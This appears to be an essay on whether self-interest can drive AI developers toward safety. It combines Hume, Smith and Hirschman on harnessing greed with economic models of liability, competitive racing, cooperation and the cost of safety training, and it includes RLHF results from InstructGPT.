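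The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) that a constitution should be designed as if every man were a knave who cared only for his private interest. He found it strange that this maxim should be true in politics when it is "false in fact". He explained that honour restrains people much less when they act together than when they act alone, because a man's own party will approve of whatever helps the party. A chamber that decides by majority will also act selfishly if only most of its members are selfish. Both observations apply to companies too.

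Hume then asked why Britain's House of Commons had not taken every other power. It controlled the government's money and could have used it to do so, and the king's veto had become little more than a formality. Hume thought the Commons held back because the Crown had paid offices to give away and many members wanted them. Their private interests restrained the body they belonged to. Opponents called this corruption, and Hume replied that some degree of it was necessary, though he did not extend this defense to secret bribes.

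*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that developers give staff more shares for meeting safety goals, which would work in the same way. A company may want to release a risky model, but the staff it needs would lose money by going along. Hume's example of the power of interest also required some members to care about the constitution for its own sake, which his maxim leaves out. He wrote that the Crown's offices were enough when "the honest and disinterested part of the house" helped.

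### Greed as the milder passion

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1977 book *The Passions and the Interests* traces how political writers came to recommend greed. According to Public Books' *B-Sides*, ancient philosophers and Christian theologians had condemned the pursuit of gain, but in the violent sixteenth and seventeenth centuries writers began to enlist it against political ambition and religious fanaticism, which were far more destructive. By the middle of the eighteenth century, writers had recast avarice as *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. Waggish's *The Passions and the Interests* notes that Hirschman summed up his thesis with the same sentence from Montesquieu that Tallarita uses. Hirschman also found it ironic, as The Great Thinkers describe, that critics later attacked capitalism for repressing human passions when its early defenders had hoped it would do exactly that.

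This defence of greed was comparative, in that making money looked harmless next to conquest and persecution. The same comparison may apply to the people who run AI companies. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, quotes a 2017 email to Musk in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, objected that a proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to. A chief executive who has to keep customers and lenders happy is probably less dangerous than one who wants to rule. But a frontier developer makes its money by building the capabilities that a would-be ruler would want. That makes AI development much harder to see as a distraction from war, which is how Hirschman's writers could treat trade.

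Bernard Mandeville, a London doctor, went further than calling greed mild and presented vice as the source of prosperity in *The Fable of the Bees*. He argued that hunger and cold force people to work, and then pride, sloth and fickleness keep them buying, while "Few Virtues employ any Hands". A Middlesex grand jury denounced the book's publisher for recommending luxury and avarice as necessary to public welfare. But Mandeville thought vice had to be managed. His last sentence before "The End" attributes the public benefit to "the dextrous Management of a skilful Politician". The Moral of the poem compares vice to a vine, which chokes other plants and runs to wood until someone ties it up and cuts it back.

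Adam Smith's version is the most familiar. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that we expect our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not from their benevolence. His "invisible hand" leads a merchant who intends only his own gain to serve the public. Smith wrote that the merchant "frequently" promotes society's interest this way, which allows for cases where he does not.

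A baker's self-interest feeds other people only when law and competition are in place. Property law stops him and his customers from stealing from each other. Contract law lets him buy flour on credit, because the miller can sue him if he doesn't pay. If he charges too much, his customers can go to another baker, and when the price of bread rises, other people can see that baking is worth taking up. Prices carry the information, but officials who can seize goods and jail people protect the exchange. Pierre de Boisguilbert, an early French advocate of leaving trade alone, thought that every tradesman would like to sell his goods at three times their value. The editor's notes to Mandeville's *Fable* quote his conclusion that nature would still keep trade fair if nobody interfered. But he made an exception for protecting everyone and preventing violence, which covers most of a legal system.

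Elections and vetoes depend on force too. A president who loses an election leaves office because soldiers and officials will no longer obey him. In each of these arrangements, someone has blocked the most direct ways for selfish people to get what they want, such as robbery, fraud or a coup, and left open some that serve other people.

### Smith's rules for banks

Smith explained in detail what banking needed before a government could safely leave it alone. Private banks in eighteenth-century Britain issued their own paper notes, which were promises to pay the holder in gold or silver. In Book II of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith pointed out that someone whose five-pound note everybody would refuse could still pass notes for sixpence, because nobody examines so small a promise closely. When these "beggarly bankers" failed, poor people who had accepted the notes in payment bore the loss.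 Smith proposed banning notes under five pounds and requiring every bank to pay its notes on demand, without conditions.

Scottish banks had recently operated without the second rule. In the early 1760s they printed an "optional clause" on their notes, which let the directors postpone payment for six months if they added interest. Some directors threatened to use it against anyone who asked for a lot of gold. People trusted the notes less as a result. In Dumfries, where the notes circulated, money was at times worth 4% less than in Carlisle, under thirty miles away, where merchants paid in coin. Parliament then banned the clause.

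Smith acknowledged that a ban on small-denomination notes interferes with the natural liberty of bankers who want to issue them and neighbours who want to accept them. But he argued that governments should restrain the liberty of a few people when it endangers the whole society, and he compared his rules to the obligation to build party walls, the walls between adjoining houses that stop a fire from spreading. A householder has reason to protect his own house, but the law requires the wall because it also protects the rest of the street.

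Smith thought that with these rules in place, banking could be perfectly free in other respects, and he welcomed the growing number of banks. Rivals were always ready to start a "malicious" run by presenting large quantities of a bank's notes for gold, so each bank had to hold enough gold to survive one. Here, a business does profit from checking another's recklessness, because the law entitles every noteholder to immediate payment. A bank that could postpone payment would have much less to fear from its rivals.

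Duncan and Nolan (2023), in *Adam Smith and the Bankers*, interpret the rules as protecting depositors, but primarily as protecting the stability of the whole monetary system. They say later regulators concentrated on the soundness of individual banks, and that this approach failed in the financial crisis of 2008–9. AI regulators could make a similar mistake by testing only for product safety.

### Would one developer check another?

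A rival developer has part of the motive that Madison and Smith relied on. If it discovers that a competitor's chatbot leaks data, it can tell the competitor's customers and win some of them over. Musk runs a competing AI company, so his lawsuit against OpenAI is a fairly pure case of ambition counteracting ambition. The lawsuit also shows the method's weakness, because Musk would gain from almost any ruling that weakened OpenAI, whether or not it made anyone safer. Tallarita notes evidence that Musk once thought OpenAI should be partly for-profit.

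Competitors have less reason to expose a dangerous model when the harm would fall on strangers rather than on the model's customers. Customers who bought a model to write software will seldom leave it because it could also help an amateur make a pathogen. A competitor that publicises the danger may even attract regulators to its own models, which probably have similar abilities, and it could do better by releasing an equally capable model as fast as possible. Members of Congress have a stronger reason to resist a president who takes power from Congress, because they lose that power themselves. A developer that endangers the public takes only customers from its rivals, and they can win those back by taking the same risk.

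Rival developers also have no legal power to veto one another's releases or demand to inspect unreleased models. Legislators could create something like Smith's right to payment on demand, for example by letting qualified outsiders test any powerful model before release and paying them for each dangerous capability they find. The compulsory third-party tests that Amodei now supports would partly achieve this, but a tester whom the developer chooses and pays would have an incentive to overlook such capabilities.

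Smith's argument for having many banks fails as well. If ten banks each issue a tenth of the country's notes, the failure of one hurts the holders of a tenth of the money. Now suppose that ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a global catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

and the catastrophe is no smaller because there are ten of them. The 1% is only an illustration, but the result does not depend on it. Adding competitors limits the damage when each can do harm only in proportion to its size.

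Lenders helped restrain the English Crown after 1688, but they were protecting a promise made to them. Before then, the Crown often changed the terms of its loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. Afterwards the king needed Parliament's consent for major changes to loans or taxes, Parliament undertook to fund the state, and both king and Parliament had reasons to keep the bargain. The political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the settlement as self-enforcing, and Free Systems would like AI developers to face similar constraints. Investors in an AI company can protect the returns they expect, as the Crown's lenders did. The public can't enforce a promise of safety in the same way, because it supplies the company with nothing it could withhold.

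Madison's republic had the same gap. Its rival offices protected people with a voice in government reasonably well, but slavery lasted under them for more than seventy years. Enslaved people could not vote, and few officeholders stood to gain by defending them. People outside an AI company are much better placed, since many of them can elect legislators who have power over it. But they have to act through government, because the company's own checks and balances give them no role.

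### What the parallel can support

Defenders of the parallel can accept nearly all of this. Madison did not expect ambition to restrain itself without a constitution, and Smith would not have freed the banks from the duty to pay on demand. Their example supports finding out who would gain by preventing the harm and, if nobody would, changing the rules until somebody does. It gives no support to the hope that companies will become safe if left alone.

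In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the modern case for this kind of liberalism, which they define as free markets "governed democratically to fix market failures". They regard externalities, one such failure, as failed bargains. If negotiating were easy, the people at risk and the company could agree on a price for stopping the risky activity. Billions of strangers cannot negotiate with an AI developer, so the law has to stand in for the bargain, for instance through liability.

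Goldstein and Salib also use history to argue for patience. Karl Marx saw real dangers in early industry, including low wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that only ending capitalism would cure them. Democracies instead built welfare states and broke up Standard Oil, which nobody could have predicted in detail. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to adapt to advanced AI too, though perhaps only after radical changes.

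These corrections came after the damage was visible. Voters could see what a monopoly did and then elect people to break it up. A catastrophe that killed most of them could not be corrected this way, so this record is a weaker guide to catastrophic risk than to problems that build up slowly. Free Systems gives another reason to act early: a drug company that behaves badly has to face courts, regulators and competitors, but an AI developer with a decisive lead might outmanoeuvre all of them.

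Free Systems' essay criticises the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. Frederick the Great of Prussia similarly ruled tolerantly without binding his successors to do the same. The essay proposes an outside board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and the power to delay any release by 90 days. It suggests that a developer worried about losing ground to competitors could promise to accept such a board once its main rivals had done so. The board would have the legal means that Madison asked for, but its members would still need a reason to use them against a rich and popular company.

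### Duty, and what payment does to it

An older tradition relies on making people better instead of making good conduct profitable. Mandeville reprinted a letter from one of his critics, who asked whether any country had ever escaped decline once it stopped supporting religion. The present-day equivalent is professional duty. A good structural engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, whatever the client offers, because engineers don't do that. Duty's great advantage over incentives is that it can work where nobody has written a rule or can observe the result. AI safety has many such situations. A researcher who notices something odd in a test late at night can investigate it or ignore it, and no bonus scheme will cover that choice.

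Duty alone is often not enough. Free Systems point out that before the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, employees had seen problems, but managers overruled or ignored them. The essay therefore raises the idea of giving staff a formal right to halt a release until someone independent has reviewed it, so that those who already want to act have the power to do so.

Some economists and psychologists think that duty and incentives can conflict. When people do something because it is right, a payment or a fine may turn it into a commercial matter, and the moral reason then motivates them less. This is usually called crowding out. If it happens, a developer can't assume that it should use as much as possible of both.

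The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and when they were late a teacher had to stay behind. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week six centres, which they had picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four made no change. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives this picture:

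| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. People usually explain this by saying that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so at first they had to guess what would happen if they were late too often, perhaps that the centre would expel the child. When the centre imposed only a small fine, they learned that it would probably do nothing worse. They came late more often over the next few weeks, received no further punishment, and had no reason to become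 more punctual when the fine ended.

The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, and six centres in one part of one city are a small sample. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from being late at all, so they don't claim that fines always backfire. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the situation in online surveys and got the opposite result. Their respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and showed no sign of the change in moral attitudes. This weakens the case for crowding out but doesn't refute it, because people may not behave in a real day-care centre as they predict they would in an imaginary one.

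For AI policy, the explanation about information may matter more than the one about guilt. A developer considering whether to release a dangerous model today does not know whether it would face ruinous lawsuits, a ban or criminal charges if things went wrong. If a legislature introduced a modest fixed penalty, the company might conclude that nothing worse would happen and budget for the penalty as a cost of doing business. The Haifa fine was similarly modest, at less than 1% of the monthly day-care fee. A regulator who can also withdraw permission to operate keeps the more serious threat in place, as a day-care centre would if it fined parents but made clear that it might still expel the child.

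Guilt matters more for a company's employees than for the company itself. By Hume's reasoning, a corporation has little sense of honour for a fine to damage, but its researchers may have a good deal, and some chose their employer for its caution. Paying them by the number of safety problems they report could encourage them to report the easy ones and treat the rest as somebody else's job. Nobody has shown that this happens at AI developers. If it did, the Haifa results suggest it might be hard to reverse, because the parents did not go back to their old habits when the fine ended.

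## When does a profit-maximising developer invest in safety?

A developer that cares only about profit will still pay for safety when the spending saves it more than it costs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mostly analyse AI companies as if they cared only about profit. They use this assumption as a worst case, because a company's other motives will usually make it more careful. They don't believe the assumption is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

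### One developer and one accident

Suppose a developer's product could cause an accident that does $1,000 million of harm. If the developer spends s million dollars on safety, the chance of the accident is 0.1/(1 + s). That is 10% with no spending and 5% after the first million, and each further million helps less. The expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its chance, is

1,000 × 0.1/(1 + s) = 100/(1 + s)

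in millions of dollars. The developer pays for a share f of this, the private share of harm, so it chooses s to make its own total cost as small as possible:

s + 100f/(1 + s)

At any level of spending, one more dollar saves the developer about 100f/(1 + s)² dollars. It should keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when

s = 10√f − 1

If the formula gives a negative number, the developer spends nothing. Society bears the whole harm, so the best amount for society is the one for f = 1. In millions of dollars, the results are:

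| Share of the harm the developer pays | Safety spending | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A developer that pays for a quarter of the harm spends less than half of what would be best for society, but that spending achieves most of the benefit. The most serious failure is in the bottom row of the table, where the developer pays for 1% of the harm and spends nothing on safety, and other people bear $99 million of the expected harm. In this example, a law that raised the developer's share from 1% to 4% would halve the danger. This result depends on the first precautions being cheap. If every precaution cost ten times as much, a developer that paid for less than 10% of the harm would still spend nothing.

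For a catastrophe, f is probably near the bottom of the table, because the harm falls on strangers and could exceed everything the company owns.

Customers can lead the developer to spend more on safety if an accident would hurt them and they can judge the risk. They will then pay less for a riskier product, so the developer bears their share of the harm as lost sales. If fines and damages cost the developer 1% of the harm and customers bear another 24%, then f, the share that counts against the developer's profit, rises from 0.01 to 0.25, and the developer spends $4 million instead of nothing. Askell and her colleagues doubt that customers can judge AI systems this well, since passengers can't evaluate aviation software either. If all the harm falls on people who aren't customers, f stays at 0.01 however much customers know.

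Safety work can also produce something else that customers want, as an "alignment windfall" does. Suppose each dollar of safety work brings in r dollars of extra profit. The dollar then really costs the developer only 1 − r, and the best amount becomes

s = 10√(f/(1 − r)) − 1

With f = 0.01, a developer that earns back 75 cents from customers for each dollar it spends on safety will spend $1 million, which halves the expected harm. To spend $9 million, it would have to earn back 99 cents per dollar. Even that would be less than the best amount for society, because customers benefit too. So when a developer pays for little of the harm it causes, its customers have to cover nearly the whole cost of protecting everyone else.

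### A developer and the firms that rent its model

Many people use AI through a company that rents a model from its developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement with one provider of a language model and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly. Events happen in this order:

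1. The provider decides how much data to use for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and their combined output determines prices.

Each unit that a firm sells costs it

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for training on too little data, and β determines how fast more data reduces that penalty. If β is 1/2, for example, quadrupling the data halves the penalty. The firm's own data counts in full towards n. The provider's data counts for less, because general training transfers imperfectly to a travel agency's work, so Tsoy raises it to a power ρ between 0 and 1.

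A firm adds data until one more unit costs as much as it saves. Its target is

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is the amount of profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. With β = 1, λ = 1 and bA = 100f, the target is 10√f, the same as in the simple model. If the provider does more of the training, the firm does correspondingly less of its own, and the total never falls.

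Competition makes the firms more careful here. A firm whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals and takes some of their customers. Winning those customers benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, with five firms selling moderately similar products and β = 1, each firm's target is about 53% above the best level for the industry under Tsoy's formulas.

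Firms can invest more in safety than is best for industry profit and still invest too little for the public. Tsoy also compares the firms' choices with the level that is best under a broader measure, which includes what consumers gain from buying the products, and finds that firms can exceed that level too if competition is intense. But this measure leaves out any harm from accidents that the firms don't pay for.

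The provider's safety training helps every firm, but its fee captures only part of each firm's gain. If it captures half of the gain, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is 1/2, the formulas imply that it uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms also do some training of their own. The firms would be better off if they all paid for more training, but each negotiates alone, and none wants to pay for its rivals' safety.

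In that situation the provider's neglect doesn't make the products less safe, but it wastes money because every firm repeats similar work to make up the difference. Neglect can lower safety once the firms have stopped doing their own training and rely entirely on the provider. Even then, the provider may supply at least as much safety as is best for the industry, because intense competition makes each firm value safety more than the industry as a whole does, and the provider can charge for that.

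Investment in safety depends little on who pays for accidents. If a regulator moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody's investment changes. Adding new liability does raise investment, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new liability acts more like a tax on using AI, and investment may fall.

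Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The cost formula suits frequent, smaller errors that become rarer as a model trains on more examples. It would miss most of the harm from a catastrophe, because a travel agency would lose very little if the model behind its chatbot helped someone make a weapon. Safety training also never makes the model less useful in this framework, because Tsoy assumes that firms have already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and that more data only brings them closer to it. The formulas therefore leave out the cost to a developer that had to remove a valuable capability to make its model safe.

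### Can a weak rule make products less safe?

In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards never reduce investment, although a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a different conclusion about a similar chain, in which a developer makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it.

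In the simplest example, the revenue from the finished product equals its safety level. The developer raises safety from zero, the specialist raises it further, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. If they divide the revenue equally, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist then raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it reached without a rule. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 by itself and will still make a tiny profit. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. (Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain over the division of revenue, which changes the profits, but safety still falls to 0.49.) If revenue is divided equally, their formulas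 imply that a standard just above 0.375 would lower safety even more, by almost a quarter.

A rule that binds both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company makes 0.25. Both would have liked this outcome without regulation too. But the specialist moves last and would save money by stopping early, so without a rule the developer couldn't rely on a promise to reach 1. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

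The two models disagree because they assume different responses from the company that adapts the AI model. Tsoy's firms top up the provider's work to a fixed total, so a provider that does less has no effect on the final product as long as the firms are still training. A weak rule therefore gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so a developer that did less would normally share the revenue from a worse product. The weak rule removes that penalty.

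Topping up seems plausible for product safety. A travel agency, for example, can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice. The agency is much less likely to be able to find and repair a dangerous capability inside a model it rents, and it would have little reason to try. So for catastrophic risk, both models suggest putting the rule on the developer, whether or not the companies that rent its model also face rules.

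### What speed does to the calculation

Safety has cost money so far, but no time. In practice a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. To include this in the simple model, suppose that the delay from each dollar of safety work costs the developer d dollars in business lost to rivals. It then spends

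s = 10√(f/(1 + d)) − 1

If d is 3, even a developer that pays for all the harm it causes spends only $4 million on safety instead of $9 million, and the expected harm doubles to $20 million. A developer that pays for a quarter of the harm spends $1.5 million, which leaves $40 million of expected harm. The business a developer loses goes to its rivals, so it isn't a loss to society. But it still lowers the developer's profit, so making companies pay for the harm they cause is no longer enough to get them to spend as much on safety as would be best for society.

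*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

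A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e stands for "enmity." If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team's capability is ahead by an amount Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level S. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below S − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most S − Δ to the runner-up, since its own AI would then work only that often. Letting the leader win is worth S(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the safest the leader can afford to be is

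S = Δ/e

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader causes a disaster 70% of the time. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the risk is 40%, and at e = 0.3 or below it disappears. Sharing the prize is therefore as good as a longer lead, and halving e has the same effect as doubling Δ. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all unless e is zero.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about the teams' capabilities. Suppose e = 1 and capability can vary by up to 0.5, half as much as safety can. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, cause a disaster 75% of the time. If they know both capabilities, the figure is 83%, because a runner-up that can see it is close behind has more reason to take risks. With five teams, the figures are 90% and 92%.

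Real AI development may lack the single finishing line that this model assumes. Askell and colleagues suggest it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they note that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that an advantage from going first leads competing companies to release too early, especially if their technologies are similar, but that a company may also delay its release too long because it wants to see what goes wrong for a rival.

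### When is it rational to cooperate?

Askell and colleagues ask when a selfish developer should be careful, given some chance p that its rival will be careful too. They give a general condition, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose these are a developer's payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 10 | 3 |

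Cutting corners pays more whatever the rival does, so a profit-maximising developer will do it even if it trusts its rival to be careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei wants the race to the top to change. Suppose customers or regulators punish a developer that cuts corners alone, so that its payoff falls from 10 to 6. Being careful is then worth 8p and cutting corners is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), so being careful is better if p is above 60%. If both developers also realise that a disaster could ruin them, the payoff when both cut corners might fall from 3 to 1, and then p only has to be above 33%.

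Cooperation also becomes easier if developers gain more from being careful together, or if a developer loses less when it is careful and its rival isn't. Closely matched developers find it harder to cooperate, because each could take the lead by breaking its word. Dealing with each other repeatedly helps, because a developer that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate. But the rival has to notice the cheating, and it may be unclear what counts as keeping a promise to develop AI responsibly.

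Being first is valuable in the drug industry too, and Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't compete by abandoning safety. They find it most plausible that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive in established industries. These pressures set a minimum safety standard that AI developers still largely lacked when the paper was written in 2019.

The question became more urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether companies interested only in profit could slow down in this way without government intervention.

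Their model has two firms, each of which can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances.

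The simplest case is a constant disaster rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm α(1 − g) in growth. If its rival slows down as well, it gets β(1 − g) of that back. The outcome depends on how λ compares with these amounts:

- If λ is below (α − β)(1 − g), the danger is too small to justify slowing down even together, and the firms can't sustain a slower pace.
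- If λ is between (α − β)(1 − g) and α(1 − g), the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above α(1 − g), unconditional racing breaks down, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1. An agreement would be most useful in the middle range, because both firms prefer pacing there but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader whose rival never slows down would be only about 1.5% worse off slowing down than racing, but that is still enough to make it race.

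Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. In the middle range, secrecy can make it harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react later. Developers that can watch each other over several years are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so transparency about unreleased models probably helps more than it hurts.

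Pacing works in this model because a disaster destroys the firms' own profits. If a disaster killed many people but left both firms in business, the λ that mattered to their shareholders would be close to zero, and the firms would race.

### How far does shared danger slow a race?

Developers may not slow down enough even if they expect a catastrophe to harm them too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the market is large enough, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes this worse because a larger share of the total goes into speed.

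Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from the prize developers compete for. Gan models three developers advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their own joint payoff. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

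Every developer would lose its whole stake in a catastrophe, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. But each also wants the prize and ignores the risk that its speed creates for the others. Gan estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that share is 44%. Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on which motive Gan removes from the model first. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing developers chose that speed, so the percentages illustrate how the incentives could combine rather than measure real companies.

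The model's policy conclusions depend less on the exact figures. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all developers would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This is a good argument for Anthropic's apparent refusal to slow down alone. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work, but in Gan's model they don't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before.

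### When profit and safety coincide

The simple model can now include both what a developer earns back from customers and what it loses through delay. It spends

s = 10√(f/(1 − r + d)) − 1

and this reaches $9 million when f + r is at least 1 + d. In words, the share of the harm the developer pays for, plus what it earns back on each dollar of safety work, has to cover that dollar and the business it loses by spending time on safety.

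A developer can plausibly meet this condition for product safety, where customers bear much of the harm and the company can fix a fault without losing its lead. If f = 0.7, r = 0.5 and d = 0.2, for example, the developer spends $9 million.

The developer also has to know how dangerous its product is, which Askell and colleagues think may be very difficult even for experts. A developer that pays for all the harm but believes accidents are a tenth as likely as they are will behave as if f were 0.1. Without pressure from customers or rivals, it would spend about $2 million and leave about $32 million of expected harm.

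Catastrophic risk could easily combine a low f with a high d. If f = 0.01, r = 0 and d = 3, the developer spends nothing, and it would still spend nothing if its share of the harm rose to 4%. A common limit on speed could bring d down to zero, but with f still at 0.01 the developer would still spend nothing. Full liability would raise its spending to only $4 million without such a limit, and to $9 million with one. A regulator could get the same result by refusing to license any model whose developer had spent less than $9 million.

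## Do customers pay for safer AI?

The best case for the proposal is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it partly for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it also made language models far more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers trained InstructGPT to write answers that the second model scored highly.

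The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. InstructGPT was also safer in ways that a customer would notice. It made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a document, and produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. For the largest model, the last stage took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. In terms of the simple model, each dollar spent on this work probably earned back more than a dollar, so a developer with no interest in safety would have paid for it. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

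These preferences came from hired contractors judging responses to customers' requests, so they don't show what customers would pay for. They also rewarded the model for following instructions. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. A customer who wanted help with a weapon would prefer a more compliant model, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that follows its users' intentions better is also easier to misuse.

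### What safety training costs

When a safety method makes a product worse, researchers call the loss an alignment tax or safety tax. Ouyang and colleagues thought developers might not adopt a method with a high tax. Their method at first made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but they removed most of the loss by also training the model on some of GPT-3's original training text.

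Recent work has looked for the safety tax in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so it is zero if the model reasons at least as well as before. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises one study in which safety training disturbed a model's reasoning and another in which training on step-by-step reasoning severely damaged a model's safety. A third study got a better balance between the two by using shorter examples of safe reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which surveys evidence of this kind, concludes that the loss depends on how researchers train and test the model, and that they should measure it each time instead of assuming it is unavoidable.

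Some safety methods seem to have very few drawbacks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the data a model learns from at the start, which had only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. In arguing for such methods, the paper also considers convenience, since developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits into their existing training process.

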